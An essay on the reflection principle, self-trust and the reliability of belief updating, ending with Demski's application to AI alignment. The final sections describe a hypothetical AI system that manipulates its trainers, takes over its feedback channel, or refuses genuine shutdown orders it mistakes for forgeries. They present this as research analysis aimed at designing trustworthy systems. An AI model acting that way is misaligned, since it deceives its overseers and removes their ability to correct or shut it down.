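Suppose that after 10,000 tosses it occurs to the referee that the coin might be fair. He ought to add that hypothesis. He can suppose it had been on his list from the start with a weight of 1%, recalculate from his records as Laskey's bounded Bayesian does, and become almost certain that the coin is fair. The calculation is entirely Bayesian, but conditioning alone could not have produced this result, because his credence in "fair" was zero or undefined before he thought of it.

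More computing power would have let the referee start with a longer list of hypotheses, but not a complete one, because Putnam's argument applies to every agent that a computer could run. If strict updating forbids adding a hypothesis late, it is a bad rule for all such agents, however fast they are. A defender who allows late additions has given up the claim that credences should change only by conditioning. He can still say that an agent should always condition on the list it has, and the bound on penalties is a good reason to say so.

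Whether agents need any further departures from Bayes' rule is harder to decide. A fair test would give two learners the same computing budget and place them in a world containing other agents with that budget. One learner would update by Bayes' rule and add hypotheses as it thought of them. The other could change its credences in any way it liked. If the first learner's total penalty stayed within some fixed number of bits of the second's, limited resources would explain nearly all the failures of Bayes' rule. If the gap grew with every prediction, the rule itself would be responsible.

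Neither side has a theorem of this kind. A logical inductor is guaranteed to do well only in the long run, with no general limit on how long that may take. The Bayesian players of Wyeth and colleagues need an oracle that no amount of computing power can provide.

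## When an agent should trust its own later beliefs

The referee who thinks of a new hypothesis after 10,000 tosses ends up with credences he could not have worked out beforehand, and so does the accountant who remembers how often her sums go wrong. Both could still have asked in advance how much they would trust those credences. A strict Bayesian who is certain that she will condition on true evidence can answer this easily, because her later credences will be the conditional credences she already holds. An agent that may change its mind in other ways needs another reason to trust its later beliefs over its current ones.

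### A fall she can see coming

Suppose a historian is 60% confident that an old letter is genuine. She has seen all the available evidence and will spend the evening thinking it over. She thinks she is equally likely to settle on 30% or 70%, so her expected later confidence is 50%.

Her credences break the martingale property, which requires a present credence to equal the expected value of the later one:

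P_now(A) = expected value of P_later(A)

Bayesians also call this the conservation of expected evidence. *Radical Probabilism* gives a proof using bets, which works like the earlier argument about the walker but without supposing that it rained. The bookmaker sells the historian a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the letter is genuine. He also pays her 50 cents to promise him one cent in the morning for each percentage point of her credence then that the letter is genuine. She considers both prices fair. In the morning he collects on the promise and uses the money to buy back the ticket.

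| Bookmaker's cash | She settles on 30% | She settles on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket | +60 cents | +60 cents |
| Buys the promise | −50 cents | −50 cents |
| Collects on the promise | +30 cents | +70 cents |
| Buys back the ticket | −30 cents | −70 cents |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents |

If she expected her credence to rise instead, the bookmaker would reverse every purchase and sale. He doesn't need to know where her credence will settle, and nobody has to find out whether the letter is genuine. He exploits the mismatch between her current credence that the letter is genuine and her current expectation of what that credence will become. As Demski points out, he doesn't profit by reaching her later opinion before she does.

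The proof makes several assumptions about betting on one's own future beliefs. The historian must have credences about her later credences, which requires some model of herself. In the morning, the bookmaker must be able to find out her credence, and she must be willing to trade at it. Announcing a false figure doesn't protect her from the loss if she must also sell the ticket at that figure, but she avoids it if she can pay out on one figure and trade at another. The promise by itself would reward her for talking herself out of believing in the letter, so her forecast must already account for any effect of making the promise. A cent must also be worth as much to her in the morning as it was the night before.

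### Why the average is not enough

The martingale property allows the historian's credence to jump as far as it likes, as long as the possible jumps balance. It doesn't require the jumps to have anything to do with the letter. Suppose she is at 60% and considers it equally likely that she will settle on 80% or 40%. Her present opinion of her own thinking could be any of these:

| Her opinion of her thinking | Chance the letter is genuine if she settles on 80% | Chance if she settles on 40% | Average |
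|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the truth | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| It is random | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| It tends to go the wrong way | 40% | 80% | 60% |

She satisfies the martingale property in every row, but so would someone about to take a pill that raised or lowered her credence by 20 points with equal probability. Checking a person or a language model for predictable drift therefore can't show whether credences change through reasoning or at random.

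Only the first row satisfies the reflection principle, which Michael Goldstein proposed in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

If an agent supposes that her later credence in a claim will be 80%, her present credence under that supposition should also be 80%, and the same holds for every other figure. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. In Weisberg's example, a person at a racetrack is sure that when her horse rounds the final bend, she will be sure it is going to lose. It would be odd for her to be confident now that it will win.

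Reflection implies the martingale property. The historian's credence in the letter is the average of her credences on each supposition about where she will settle, weighted by how likely she considers each. Reflection lets her replace each of those conditional credences with the later credence itself:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

The right-hand side is now her credence in the letter, and the left-hand side is the expected value of her later credence.

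A bookmaker can also exploit someone who satisfies the martingale property but breaks reflection. The historian in the second row is an example. She thinks that if she settles on 80%, the letter is only 60% likely to be genuine. The bookmaker pays her 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the letter is genuine, and they agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 80%. He also bets her 10 cents, at even odds, that she won't reach it. He gains 10 cents either way. If she reaches 80%, he loses the bet but sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, making 20 cents on the ticket. If she doesn't, they cancel the sale and he wins the bet.

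Briggs lists three assumptions behind this argument. The historian must have a credence in the letter on the supposition that she reaches 80%. She must still have a credence in it the next morning. She must also give the supposition a probability above zero.

Demski's objection to Lewis's Dutch book doesn't help here, because the bookmaker uses only credences that the historian already has. A radical probabilist who takes Dutch books seriously therefore has to explain when reflection fails and why.

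### Meals, drugs and a magician

In Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti for dinner knows that in a year he will have forgotten the meal and will remember only that he has spaghetti about one night in ten. His credence that he ate spaghetti that night will then be 10%. Reflection therefore requires him to be only 10% confident of it now, even though he can see that he is eating spaghetti.

David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain they will take it tonight would have to be 99% confident of this in the afternoon if they trusted their later beliefs. Demski's example is a psychedelic pill that changes a person's beliefs arbitrarily.

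Both the diner and the LSQ taker also break the martingale property, so a bookmaker can easily profit from them. He can charge the diner $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if tonight's dinner is spaghetti, then buy it back a year later for 10 cents. The diner is right to be certain about his dinner even though he can foresee this loss.

In other cases, an agent should disregard a later belief even though her mind will be working properly. Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller whose route to Shangri-La, by the mountains or by the sea, depends on a fair coin toss. If she goes by sea, monks will replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. She takes the mountain road, so she knows how the coin landed. When she arrives, her memories will be accurate and unaltered. But she will also know that she would have the same memories if she had come by sea, so her credence that she came by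 the mountains will drop to 50%. That credence will be reasonable given the evidence she will have then, but she should ignore it while she can see the mountains.

Patrick Maher's example involves Persi, a magician. You are 90% confident that he knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he is so eloquent that he will convince you he does, whether or not it's true. Suppose that he names a side at random if he doesn't know. If he tells you "heads" you will become certain of heads, but for now your credence in heads on that supposition should be:

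0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

Some proposed counterexamples are less convincing. In one that Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made an important discovery. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason, so she suspects that she will too. Reflection then requires her to lower her credence in it now. Briggs thinks she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is different from having it. But if nine in ten such discoveries turn out to be wrong, that record is evidence she already has, and she should lower her credence because of it.

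The hardest case for a radical probabilist comes from Briggs. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that studying there would make her believe in God. She shouldn't treat her enrolment as evidence that God exists. Yet her views will change through years of conversation and thought, without anyone drugging her or making her forget anything.

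### Repairs to the principle

Christensen responds by rejecting all Dutch book arguments that involve beliefs held at different times. He thinks a person who believes something on Monday and denies it on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs replies that people have to make plans and carry out long chains of reasoning, so a person's earlier and later beliefs should be more coherent with each other than the beliefs of two strangers.

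Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock propose that reflection describes a mildly idealized person, whom they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he expects his overestimates and underestimates to balance. Briggs objects that ordinary people aren't like Joe and would be unwise to imitate him, since it can't be wrong to admit that one might make a mistake. Even for Joe, balanced errors give the martingale property but not reflection. If his errors are noise of 20 points in either direction, he belongs in the second row of the historian's table.

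van Fraassen (1995) compares such critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. His defence of reflection in that paper doesn't depend on Dutch books, and it also covers people whose opinions are too vague to be single numbers. According to Weisberg, it includes a weaker principle called General Reflection. For precise credences, this requires only that a present credence lie somewhere between the lowest and highest credences the agent foresees having at a given later time.

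The diner fails even this requirement, because the only later credence he foresees is 10%. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows Bayes' rule satisfies General Reflection. Weisberg argues instead that it is satisfied by someone who expects to follow the rule, whose possible evidence forms a partition, and who knows her own conditional credences. The diner may have followed the rule perfectly until tonight, but he rightly expects to break it by forgetting. Weisberg informally estimates that Bayesians almost universally reject reflection, though most accept something close to conditioning.

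Briggs's Qualified Reflection requires an agent to obey the reflection principle if she is certain that she will condition on true evidence. Briggs also assumes that the possible evidence forms a partition, that the agent knows her own credences, and that she is certain conditioning is the right way to update.

Suppose the historian sends the ink for a test with three possible results. The letter is 80% likely to be genuine given the first result, 80% given the second, and 40% given the third. If she is certain that she will condition on the true result, she will end at 80% only if the result is the first or the second. Since the letter is 80% likely to be genuine given each of these results, it is also 80% likely given that one of them occurred. The same reasoning works for any figure she might reach, so reflection follows from the probability axioms without any appeal to bets.

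Nobody can be certain of conditioning faultlessly in future. Briggs therefore adds a further principle, Distorted Reflection, under which an agent who is nearly certain should come close to obeying reflection. Suppose the historian considers it 2% likely that something unrelated to the letter will push her to 80%, and otherwise trusts her thinking, which is equally likely to end at 80% or 40%. On the supposition that she ends at 80%, her present credence should be:

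(0.02 × 60% + 0.49 × 80%) / 0.51 ≈ 79%

If the chance of interference were 20%, the figure would be about 73%.

The bookmaker can still take money from the person who expects to swallow LSQ. This afternoon he buys from her, for almost nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, and tonight he sells it back to her for 99 cents. Briggs thinks this kind of Dutch book reveals self-doubt, which is less blameworthy than the incoherence revealed by Lewis's argument for Bayes' rule. That fits the example well, because the loss comes from tonight's purchase, which she already disapproves of this afternoon. She could avoid the sure loss by becoming more confident this afternoon that she can fly, but that belief would be ridiculous. She would do better to prevent tonight's purchase, for example by leaving her money with a friend.

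### Trusting a process

A historian who is only going to think won't condition on a test result or anything else. Qualified Reflection therefore doesn't require her to trust the conclusion she will reach, even if she has excellent reasons to.

*Radical Probabilism* offers a different qualification. A radical probabilist does not trust whatever she will believe next. She has some idea of a virtuous epistemic process, meaning a way of forming beliefs whose next output she is willing to believe before she knows what it is. Reflection applies to the outputs of that process:

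P_now(A | the process next gives A the credence r) = r

The process an agent trusts is usually her own thinking, and its next output is her next credence. If she takes the pill, she still has a credence the next morning, but the process she trusted didn't produce it.

Suppose the historian thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will drug her tea and leave her 99% confident in the letter, whatever the truth. If he doesn't, she will think undisturbed and is equally likely to settle on 80% or 40%. The expected value of her later credence is:

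0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 60% = 67.8%

She should stay at 60%, because the extra 7.8 points come entirely from the tea. Her credences violate the martingale property if "later credence" means the one she will actually have tomorrow, but satisfy it if it means the one she would reach by undisturbed thinking. A bookmaker can exploit the gap only if she keeps trading after drinking the tea.

An agent can also trust someone else's reasoning process. Demski distinguishes several degrees of this trust. The historian might defer to an expert on handwriting if they have both thought for the same length of time, or she might defer to him even if she has thought all week and he has thought for five minutes. She might also not defer to him however long he thinks, and both could still be perfectly rational. They will tend to agree eventually where they get good feedback, as with predictions they can check.

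An agent therefore can't simply swap one good reasoning process for another. Suppose the historian thinks for an hour, adopts the expert's credences, and continues from there. Each of them may have reasoned well throughout, but if she doesn't trust the expert, she has no reason to trust the combined sequence, and by her standards the switch is a disruption like the pill.

This answer deals with LSQ and the forgotten dinner, but it depends mostly on what counts as "virtuous". A defender could dismiss any counterexample by declaring the process behind it not virtuous. The applicant to William James University needs to know whether four years of seminars would continue her thinking or derail it, and she can't work that out from the formula. Demski admits that people generally can't specify what would count as a proper continuation of their own reasoning. How to judge a process is a further problem,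 but the attitude of trust can at least be defined exactly.

### Changes that should improve decisions

*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes van Fraassen's original principle as being about "learning or favorable epistemic changes in general". One way to define a favourable change is by its expected effect on decisions. Suppose an agent can choose now, or wait without penalty and choose using her later credences. The change in her credences counts as genuine learning if, for every choice she might face, she now expects waiting to turn out at least as well as choosing now.

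Good's theorem about free information, which Pettigrew used to explain why an agent should reason, implies that conditioning on true evidence from a partition passes this test. The converse is more useful to a radical probabilist. If a change passes the test, the agent's credences about it must satisfy reflection, whether or not she conditions on anything.

The historian's case shows why. She now thinks that if she ends up 80% confident in the letter, it is only 60% likely to be genuine. Suppose someone offers her a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the letter is genuine and is fully refunded if she doesn't reach 80%. If she decides now, she will refuse it and break even. If she waits and reaches 80%, she will value the ticket at 80 cents and buy it. By her present credences, that purchase loses 10 cents on average, and she has a 50% chance of making it, so she expects to lose 5 cents by waiting.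 The change therefore fails the test.

Now suppose she considers the letter 90% likely to be genuine if she later settles on 80%. She would want to take the same offer at 85 cents now but would turn it down after reaching 80%, so she again expects to do worse by waiting. Whenever her conditional credence differs from the later credence, a price between the two creates the same problem, so she passes the test only if the two match, as reflection requires.

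The proof assumes that she expects to choose by her later credences. She must also expect to know what those credences are, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the refund applied. The proof covers only later credences to which she gives a probability above zero. It also assumes that neither the offer nor the waiting affects whether the letter is genuine, and that "every choice" includes tickets whose terms depend on her own later credence.

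That last condition matters more than it may seem. Suppose a cautious colleague is 50% confident that the letter is genuine and is equally likely to settle later on 60% or 40%. He now thinks the letter is 90% likely to be genuine if he settles on 60%, and 10% likely if he settles on 40%. He breaks reflection because his later credences will understate how well his thinking tracks the truth. But if he faces only choices that depend on whether the letter is genuine, he never expects to do worse by waiting. At a price of 50 cents he will buy a ticket only when he has good reason to, and at 70 cents he won't buy one now or later. He fails the full test only because of tickets like the one with the refund.

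He does meet a weaker standard of trust. If he supposes that his later credence will be at least some figure, his present credence under that supposition is at least that figure, and the same holds for "at most". For example, if he supposes that he will reach at least 60%, he now considers the letter 90% likely to be genuine. This standard suits an agent who believes that a process points in the right direction but doubts that its numbers are exactly right. An agent who must rely on a slow or timid adviser, including her own later self, may have no better option.

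An obvious objection is that the learning test is circular. The historian uses her present credences, including those about how well she thinks, to judge whether waiting will improve her decisions. Someone who believes that LSQ reveals hidden truths will expect to make better decisions after taking it, and the drug will pass his test. So the test can't show people that a process deserves trust unless they already trust it.

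The objection is correct, but it applies just as well to Greaves and Wallace's argument for Bayes' rule, which also evaluates a plan by the credences the agent has when she makes it. The theorem connects two attitudes that a person might otherwise hold separately. Suppose the applicant is willing to leave every important decision until after her doctorate, including decisions that turn on whether God exists, but refuses to become any more confident in God on the supposition that she will graduate as a believer. She can't consistently do both, so she has to decide whether she expects the doctorate to educate her or to convert her. She may find questions about particular decisions easier to answer than a general question about virtue.

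### A sentence about its own price

A logical inductor seems a good candidate for an agent with a trustworthy process, because its later prices come from more computation. *Radical Probabilism* reports that strong self-trust, Demski's name for reflection, holds in Skyrms's formal version of the theory under a further condition. But it adds that the principle is a little too strong, and that Garrabrant and colleagues give good reasons to replace it with a weaker one.

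The difficulty comes from sentences about the inductor itself. Let L be the sentence "on day 100, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". Formal arithmetic can express sentences like this. On day 10, reflection requires the inductor to value L at 60 cents on the supposition that its price on day 100 will be 60 cents. But on that supposition L is false and worth nothing. If the later price is 40 cents, L is true and worth a dollar. No later price is the right one:

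| Supposed price on day 100 | What reflection requires on day 10 | What L is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 0 cents | $1 |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | $1 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | $0 |
| 60 cents | 60 cents | $0 |
| $1 | $1 | $0 |

More computing power doesn't help, because any agent that understands L will face the same table. The agent shouldn't conclude that its later thinking is unreliable, since it may be able to predict that thinking exactly. Traders will buy L below 50 cents and sell it above, so the price on day 100 should be extremely close to 50 cents. Whether it falls just below or just above depends on digits far past the decimal point, which the inductor can't predict on day 10, so a price of about 50 cents is sensible then too. The expected later price is also about 50 cents, so the martingale property still holds even though reflection fails.

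The weaker standard that the cautious colleague met also fails if the cut-off is sharp. L's truth depends only on whether its later price is below 50 cents, so on the supposition that the price will be at least 50 cents, L is certainly false. Its value is then zero, but the standard requires at least 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem blurs the line. In place of a supposition that is either true or false, it uses a weight. The weight is 0 if the later price is at or below some figure p, and it rises steadily to 1 as the later price climbs to slightly above p. With p written as a fraction of a dollar, the theorem requires, roughly:

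expected value of (weight if L is true, 0 if L is false) ≥ p × expected weight

The price of L on day 100 will be within a tiny fraction of a cent of 50. If p is 50 cents and the weight reaches 1 at 51 cents, the weight will be almost 0 whether the price is above or below 50. Both sides of the inequality are then close to 0, and L causes no problem. If p is 45 cents, the weight will be 1, and the inequality requires L to be worth at least 45 cents on day 10, when it is worth about 50. For ordinary sentences, the softened condition is still nearly as strong as the original. If the inductor expects a sentence's price to end up clearly above 80 cents, it must already value the sentence at about 80 cents or more.

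Like the rest of the theory, this result holds only in the long run, and it covers only the prices that the algorithm defines. If a fault corrupts the machine's memory overnight, the number it displays in the morning is not the algorithm's next price, and the inductor has no more reason to trust that number than the historian has to trust her opinion after drinking the tea.

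## What makes a process of thinking trustworthy

A reader asked Demski whether a radical probabilist could have such a loose idea of virtue that she trusts whatever she believes next. Demski conceded that the axioms don't rule this out. He had been describing what he saw as the sensible interpretation of them, and he said this part of his theory needed more work.

Suppose a collector believes that horoscopes reveal whether old letters are genuine. He is 60% confident that a particular letter is genuine, and he thinks tonight's horoscope is equally likely to leave him at 90% or 30%. Given that he will end at 90%, his current confidence in the letter is 90%, and likewise for 30%. He therefore satisfies the reflection principle, and a bookmaker who knows no more than he does can't guarantee a profit from him. He would be incoherent only if his current confidence differed from the average of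 the two, for instance if it were 70%.

A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* made a similar complaint, that the formal theory leaves virtue as a free parameter. Demski replied that a virtuous epistemic process is a logical inductor. That answer excludes the collector if experts eventually settle which of his letters are genuine. Suppose 60% of them are, whatever the horoscope said. A trader who buys tickets from him at 30 cents and sells them to him at 90 cents makes an average of 30 cents a letter and can go on forever. But the collector could trust his horoscope for the first million letters and still become a logical inductor afterwards. The answer also fails to exclude him if nobody ever finds out which letters are genuine, because the trader's bets then never pay out.

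The same commenter pointed out that checking a process for Dutch books requires knowing which future beliefs belong to it. A person who may have been drugged can't tell from a mathematical definition of the process whether this morning's opinion came from it.

### When one agent endorses another

Two logical inductors need not defer to each other, just as the historian need not defer to her handwriting expert. Demski claims that they will come to agree where they get enough feedback, but this claim rests on an unpublished theorem. He sees no reason for either to trust the other on sentences that nobody can prove or refute, even if one has run for far longer.

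In *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay from November 2025, Demski gives a name to the attitude they lack. Alice endorses Bob on a question if she expects to adopt his credence on learning it:

P_Alice(A | P_Bob(A) = r) = r

If Bob is Alice's future self, endorsing his beliefs amounts to the reflection principle. Alice may endorse Bob on everything or on only one question, and the definition also covers his estimates and decisions. A strict Bayesian who endorses Bob is certain to adopt his credence when she learns it, while a radical probabilist only expects to. She may end up not adopting it, perhaps because she hadn't imagined the situation vividly enough, and Demski doesn't consider that irrational.

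An agent can endorse another agent's beliefs without knowing what they are. Suppose Alice has to guess the factors of a large number. Before running a good factoring program, she can decide to replace her own credences with its output. *Reflective Bayesianism* uses this case to show how an agent can justify an update that doesn't follow Bayes' rule. The case is easy because Alice can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

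Trust is harder when two people interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose Alice and Bob will both see a test of the ink on a letter. They consider the two possible results equally likely, but they learned about ink in different archives:

| Result | Alice's credence that the letter is genuine | Bob's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ink rich in iron | 80% | 20% |
| Ink poor in iron | 20% | 80% |

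Alice and Bob both start with a credence of 50%, plan to follow Bayes' rule, and endorse their own later credences. But Alice's present credence, conditional on Bob reaching 80%, is 20%.

Now suppose Alice plans to switch to Bob's credences after the test. Before the test, she makes two deals with a bookmaker over tickets that pay $1 if the letter is genuine. She sells him one for 20 cents, with the sale cancelled if the ink is rich in iron, and buys one from him for 80 cents, with the sale cancelled if the ink is poor in iron. She considers both deals fair. After the test, she adopts Bob's credences. If the ink is poor in iron, she pays 80 cents to buy her ticket back. If it is rich, she sells her ticket back for 20 cents. She loses 60 cents either way, even though her original credences and Bob's are each coherent.

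Bob would lose the same amount by switching to Alice's credences. Their credences alone can't show which of them understands ink, so someone has to compare their predictions with what happens.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen. More exactly, for any probability p and any margin, however small, the proportion of forecasts within that margin of p that come true must settle within the same margin of p. If Alice is right about ink, she will pass this test and Bob will fail it, because only about 20% of the letters he gives an 80% chance of being genuine will be genuine.

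But a calibrated forecaster can still be a poor one. *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of the sequence 010101, continued forever. Half the digits are 1s, so someone who always gives a 1 a probability of one third is not calibrated. Someone who always gives it 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though he has missed an obvious pattern.

Suppose that before each digit, a shop offers a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 1:

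| Forecast for a 1 | Calibrated? | Tickets bought | Average profit per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one third | No | None | 0 cents |
| Always 50% | Yes | All | 10 cents |
| 0% and 100% in turn | Yes | Every second one | 30 cents |

Demski argues that calibration matters because very simple adjustments can't improve a calibrated forecaster's decisions. The person who says 50% would gain nothing by becoming bolder or more cautious in general, but the person who says one third could improve by raising that figure. Correcting a figure is also often easier than finding a new hypothesis. Demski imagines an alien who finds it hard to think of the hypothesis "every other digit" but can still see that one third is too low.

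Demski also warns that calibration is computationally difficult in general, though people seem to improve with practice. Someone who promises to correct any error she notices can't conclude that she is calibrated, because she may suspect that her estimates are wrong without knowing in which direction. The long-run definition of calibration has no time limit, so a forecaster who is badly wrong for ten years and right ever after counts as calibrated.

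A short record can't show precisely how reliable a forecaster is. If someone makes 100 independent forecasts at 80% and that figure is right, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from 72 to 88 to come true. So if 80 come true, the right figure could still be 75% or 85%.

### Betting against a forecaster

Vovk proposes a more demanding test. A sceptic starts with $1 and may never go into debt. Whenever the forecaster announces new probabilities, the sceptic can buy or sell tickets at those prices, then close his bets at the next prices announced. The more his capital grows, the stronger the evidence against the forecaster.

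Suppose a forecaster's probability that workers will finish a bridge this year keeps moving from 50% to 90% and back. The sceptic spends his dollar on two tickets at 50 cents each and sells them at 90 cents each, which gives him $1.80. When the forecast falls back to 50%, he repeats the trade. Each cycle multiplies his capital by 1.8, so after five cycles he has about $19.

Vovk's theorem on unannounced updates still holds, because the sceptic would have lost everything if the forecast had gone from 50% to 0%. If the forecaster's probabilities were sound, a sceptic who chose his strategy beforehand would have at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever multiplying his capital by 19. The evidence against the forecaster is much stronger than that, because the sceptic could also have bet on the falls. At 90%, a ticket against the bridge costs 10 cents, and he could have sold it for 50 cents once the forecast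 returned to 50%. Betting on the four falls between the five rises would have multiplied his capital by a further 625, to about $11,800.

An agent can depart from Bayes' rule and still pass the sceptic's test. Vovk separates the sceptic's profit into what he makes from betting on the next outcome and what he makes from the gap between the agent's new probabilities and those Bayes' rule would have given. A strict Bayesian has no such gap, and with any other agent the sceptic can profit from it on average only if he can predict its direction.

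The calibrated forecaster who gives every digit of 010101... a 50% chance also fails this test. A sceptic who starts with $1 and bets all his money on alternation each time has $1,024 after ten digits. He must choose his strategy before he sees the digits, since anyone can describe a winning strategy afterwards. Unlike the criterion for logical induction, the sceptic's capital can be used to judge the forecaster on any day.

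Passing the test also matters for decisions. Suppose someone makes 10,000 decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next day's weather, and always picks the option with the lowest expected loss according to the forecaster. A result proved by Vovk implies that, for any rival way of deciding, either her total loss exceeds the rival's by less than about 430, or a sceptic using a strategy designed for the comparison has multiplied his capital by at least 100. If the losses depend on the weather over the whole week ahead, this bound rises from about 430 to about 1,140.

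There is no similar guarantee if all the decisions depend on one distant event. If that event has a 40% chance of happening, the best policy is to bet against it every time, which has a 40% chance of losing every bet. Vovk also assumes that the decisions don't affect the forecasts or the outcomes. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for someone who can influence the people who judge her.

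Vovk extends the test to Jeffrey's setting, in which nobody learns an outcome for certain. He compares the original setting to futures contracts, which eventually settle, and Jeffrey's to stocks, whose prices can keep changing forever. A sceptic can still profit from a forecaster whose probabilities swing back and forth. But a collector who stays 90% confident for life that a letter is genuine gives the sceptic nothing to bet on, even if the letter is a forgery.

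### Reliability in similar situations

A forecaster may also have a good record because he was lucky. Reliabilists in epistemology therefore look beyond the record and hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs across a range of similar situations. Credences aren't true or false, so Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, measures the reliability of a process for updating credences by the average accuracy of the credences it would produce across relevantly similar situations.

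In Beddor's main example, it is raining in half of the similar situations, and a glance out of the window gives the right impression 90% of the time. Take accuracy to be 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, and consider only the situations in which the person looks outside:

| Process | Credence in rain if it looks wet | Credence in rain if it looks dry | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
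| Trust the window | 90% | 10% | 0.91 |
| Ignore the window | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Treat a wet look as a sign of dry weather | 10% | 90% | 0.27 |

Someone who starts out convinced that streets look wet mainly when it is dry could reach the bottom row by following Bayes' rule correctly. Beddor describes a similar character, Ira, who is coherent but becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green with each green emerald he sees. Greaves and Wallace showed that such a person expects conditioning to be the most accurate policy. Beddor points out that Ira is wrong about this and would be more accurate if he conditioned somebody else's prior on his evidence.

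Beddor still treats Bayes' rule as an ideal. If the agent learns only truths and its possible evidence forms a partition, conditioning the most reliable prior is the most reliable process that responds only to what the agent learns. For a finite set of similar situations, that prior treats them all as equally likely. But Beddor doesn't require every agent to meet this ideal. He suggests that a process is reliable enough if it scores as well as any that the agent can use, so someone with a poor memory may be justified in relying on a rule of thumb. According to Beddor, earlier reliabilist accounts of credence by Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew conflict with Bayesianism more directly, because they allow an agent to break Bayesian norms and still have fully justified credences.

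Beddor leaves open which situations count as similar. Suppose a benevolent demon makes Ira's strange predictions always come true, and would do so in all nearby possibilities. Ira is then reliable if "similar" means nearby, but unreliable if it means having normal conditions for using one's mind, because a demon's help isn't a normal condition.

Whether a process is reliable is also a fact about the world, and the agent may have no way to check it. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne never compares her car's fuel gauge with anything else. Each day she reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and counts this as another day on which the gauge was right. After a week she decides that the gauge is reliable. Beddor explains that she has learned only what the gauge read, and that conditioning on those readings cannot make her more confident in the gauge than they warrant.

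The collector would make Roxanne's mistake if he judged whether his horoscopes were trustworthy using the opinions he got from them. An agent risks the same error if it checks its thinking only by more thinking.

### Endorsement and legitimacy

*Legitimate Deliberation* starts from the possibility that Alice endorses the wrong things. Demski uses "legitimacy" for the standard she should try to meet when deciding whose reasoning to trust. He compares endorsement to what someone prefers and legitimacy to what is good. The word also suggests legitimate authority, and he notes that society already treats some states of mind as lacking that authority. For example, courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk.

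The difference matters when someone designs an AI system to earn trust. A designer might train the system to predict what Alice would endorse, then have it search for whatever she would endorse most. Demski expects this to fail because the search would probably find a flaw in her judgement.

Suppose the system can choose among 100,000 arguments about a letter, and ten of them are fallacies that Alice would find more convincing than any sound argument. If it picks at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing her a fallacy. If it picks the argument she would endorse most, it will always show her one. Demski suggests that a designer could at least "quantilize", which means having the system pick at random from the options near the top. If it picks from the top tenth, the chance is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. That limits the damage, but the system still selects for what Alice would approve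 of.

His own proposal is to train a system to recognise legitimate reasoning, have it try to reason legitimately at every step, and then have people and the system work together to improve the system's understanding of legitimacy. This process can fail if the people deliberately teach the system falsehoods.

### An AI system that trusts its own future

Suppose an AI system perfectly obeys the reflection principle, and its "future self" includes the versions that people will produce by training it further. It can usually predict what that training will teach it. If it foresees on Tuesday that its trainers will conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it already believes this and shuts down. If it foresees only that they will tell it on Wednesday to shut down that day, it prepares and waits. Demski compares the system to a device that lets people send messages to their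 earlier selves.

A system like this seems easy to correct. But suppose it is considering a risky plan that it thinks has a 5% chance of being safe. If it presents the evidence honestly, it expects training to leave its credence at 5%. If it flatters and misleads its trainers first, it expects them to reward it for calling the plan safe, until it is 99% confident that the plan is safe. If it trusts all its future beliefs, its credences now are:

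| What it does | Credence now that the plan is safe, if it trusts every future belief | If it discounts beliefs that come from manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the evidence honestly | 5% | 5% |
| Manipulates its trainers | 99% | 5% |

The system that trusts every future belief would expect manipulating people to make the plan safer. It would also have a reason to take over the feedback channel and then judge that it had been right to do so. Unlike the decision-maker in Vovk's theorem, it can influence both the outcome and how that outcome is judged.

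Demski therefore wants the system to trust its future beliefs only as far as it expects them to be legitimate. A system that discounts the results of manipulation gains nothing by manipulating anyone. It also has no reason to avoid honest feedback or resist an honest instruction to shut down. This works only if the system correctly expects most of its feedback to be legitimate.

The proposal gives the system grounds to reject some instructions, and the system may misjudge which ones. Suppose that one shutdown order in 1,000 is forged, and that the system recognises 99% of forgeries but mistakes 1% of genuine orders for forgeries. Out of 100,000 orders, it would reject 99 forged ones and 999 genuine ones. About nine in ten of the orders it rejected would have come from the people entitled to give them.

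### Whether errors shrink or grow

The system would have to recognise forms of manipulation that nobody has described. Demski doubts that a short formula can do this. He lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, including valid logic, few assumptions, success in similar cases, openness to objections, and no wish to reach a particular conclusion. For some decisions, he adds a fair trial or a democratic vote.

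Nobody can write out the whole standard, so he hopes that an approximate version will be good enough to improve itself. He compares this with an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible system will help people make it more corrigible.

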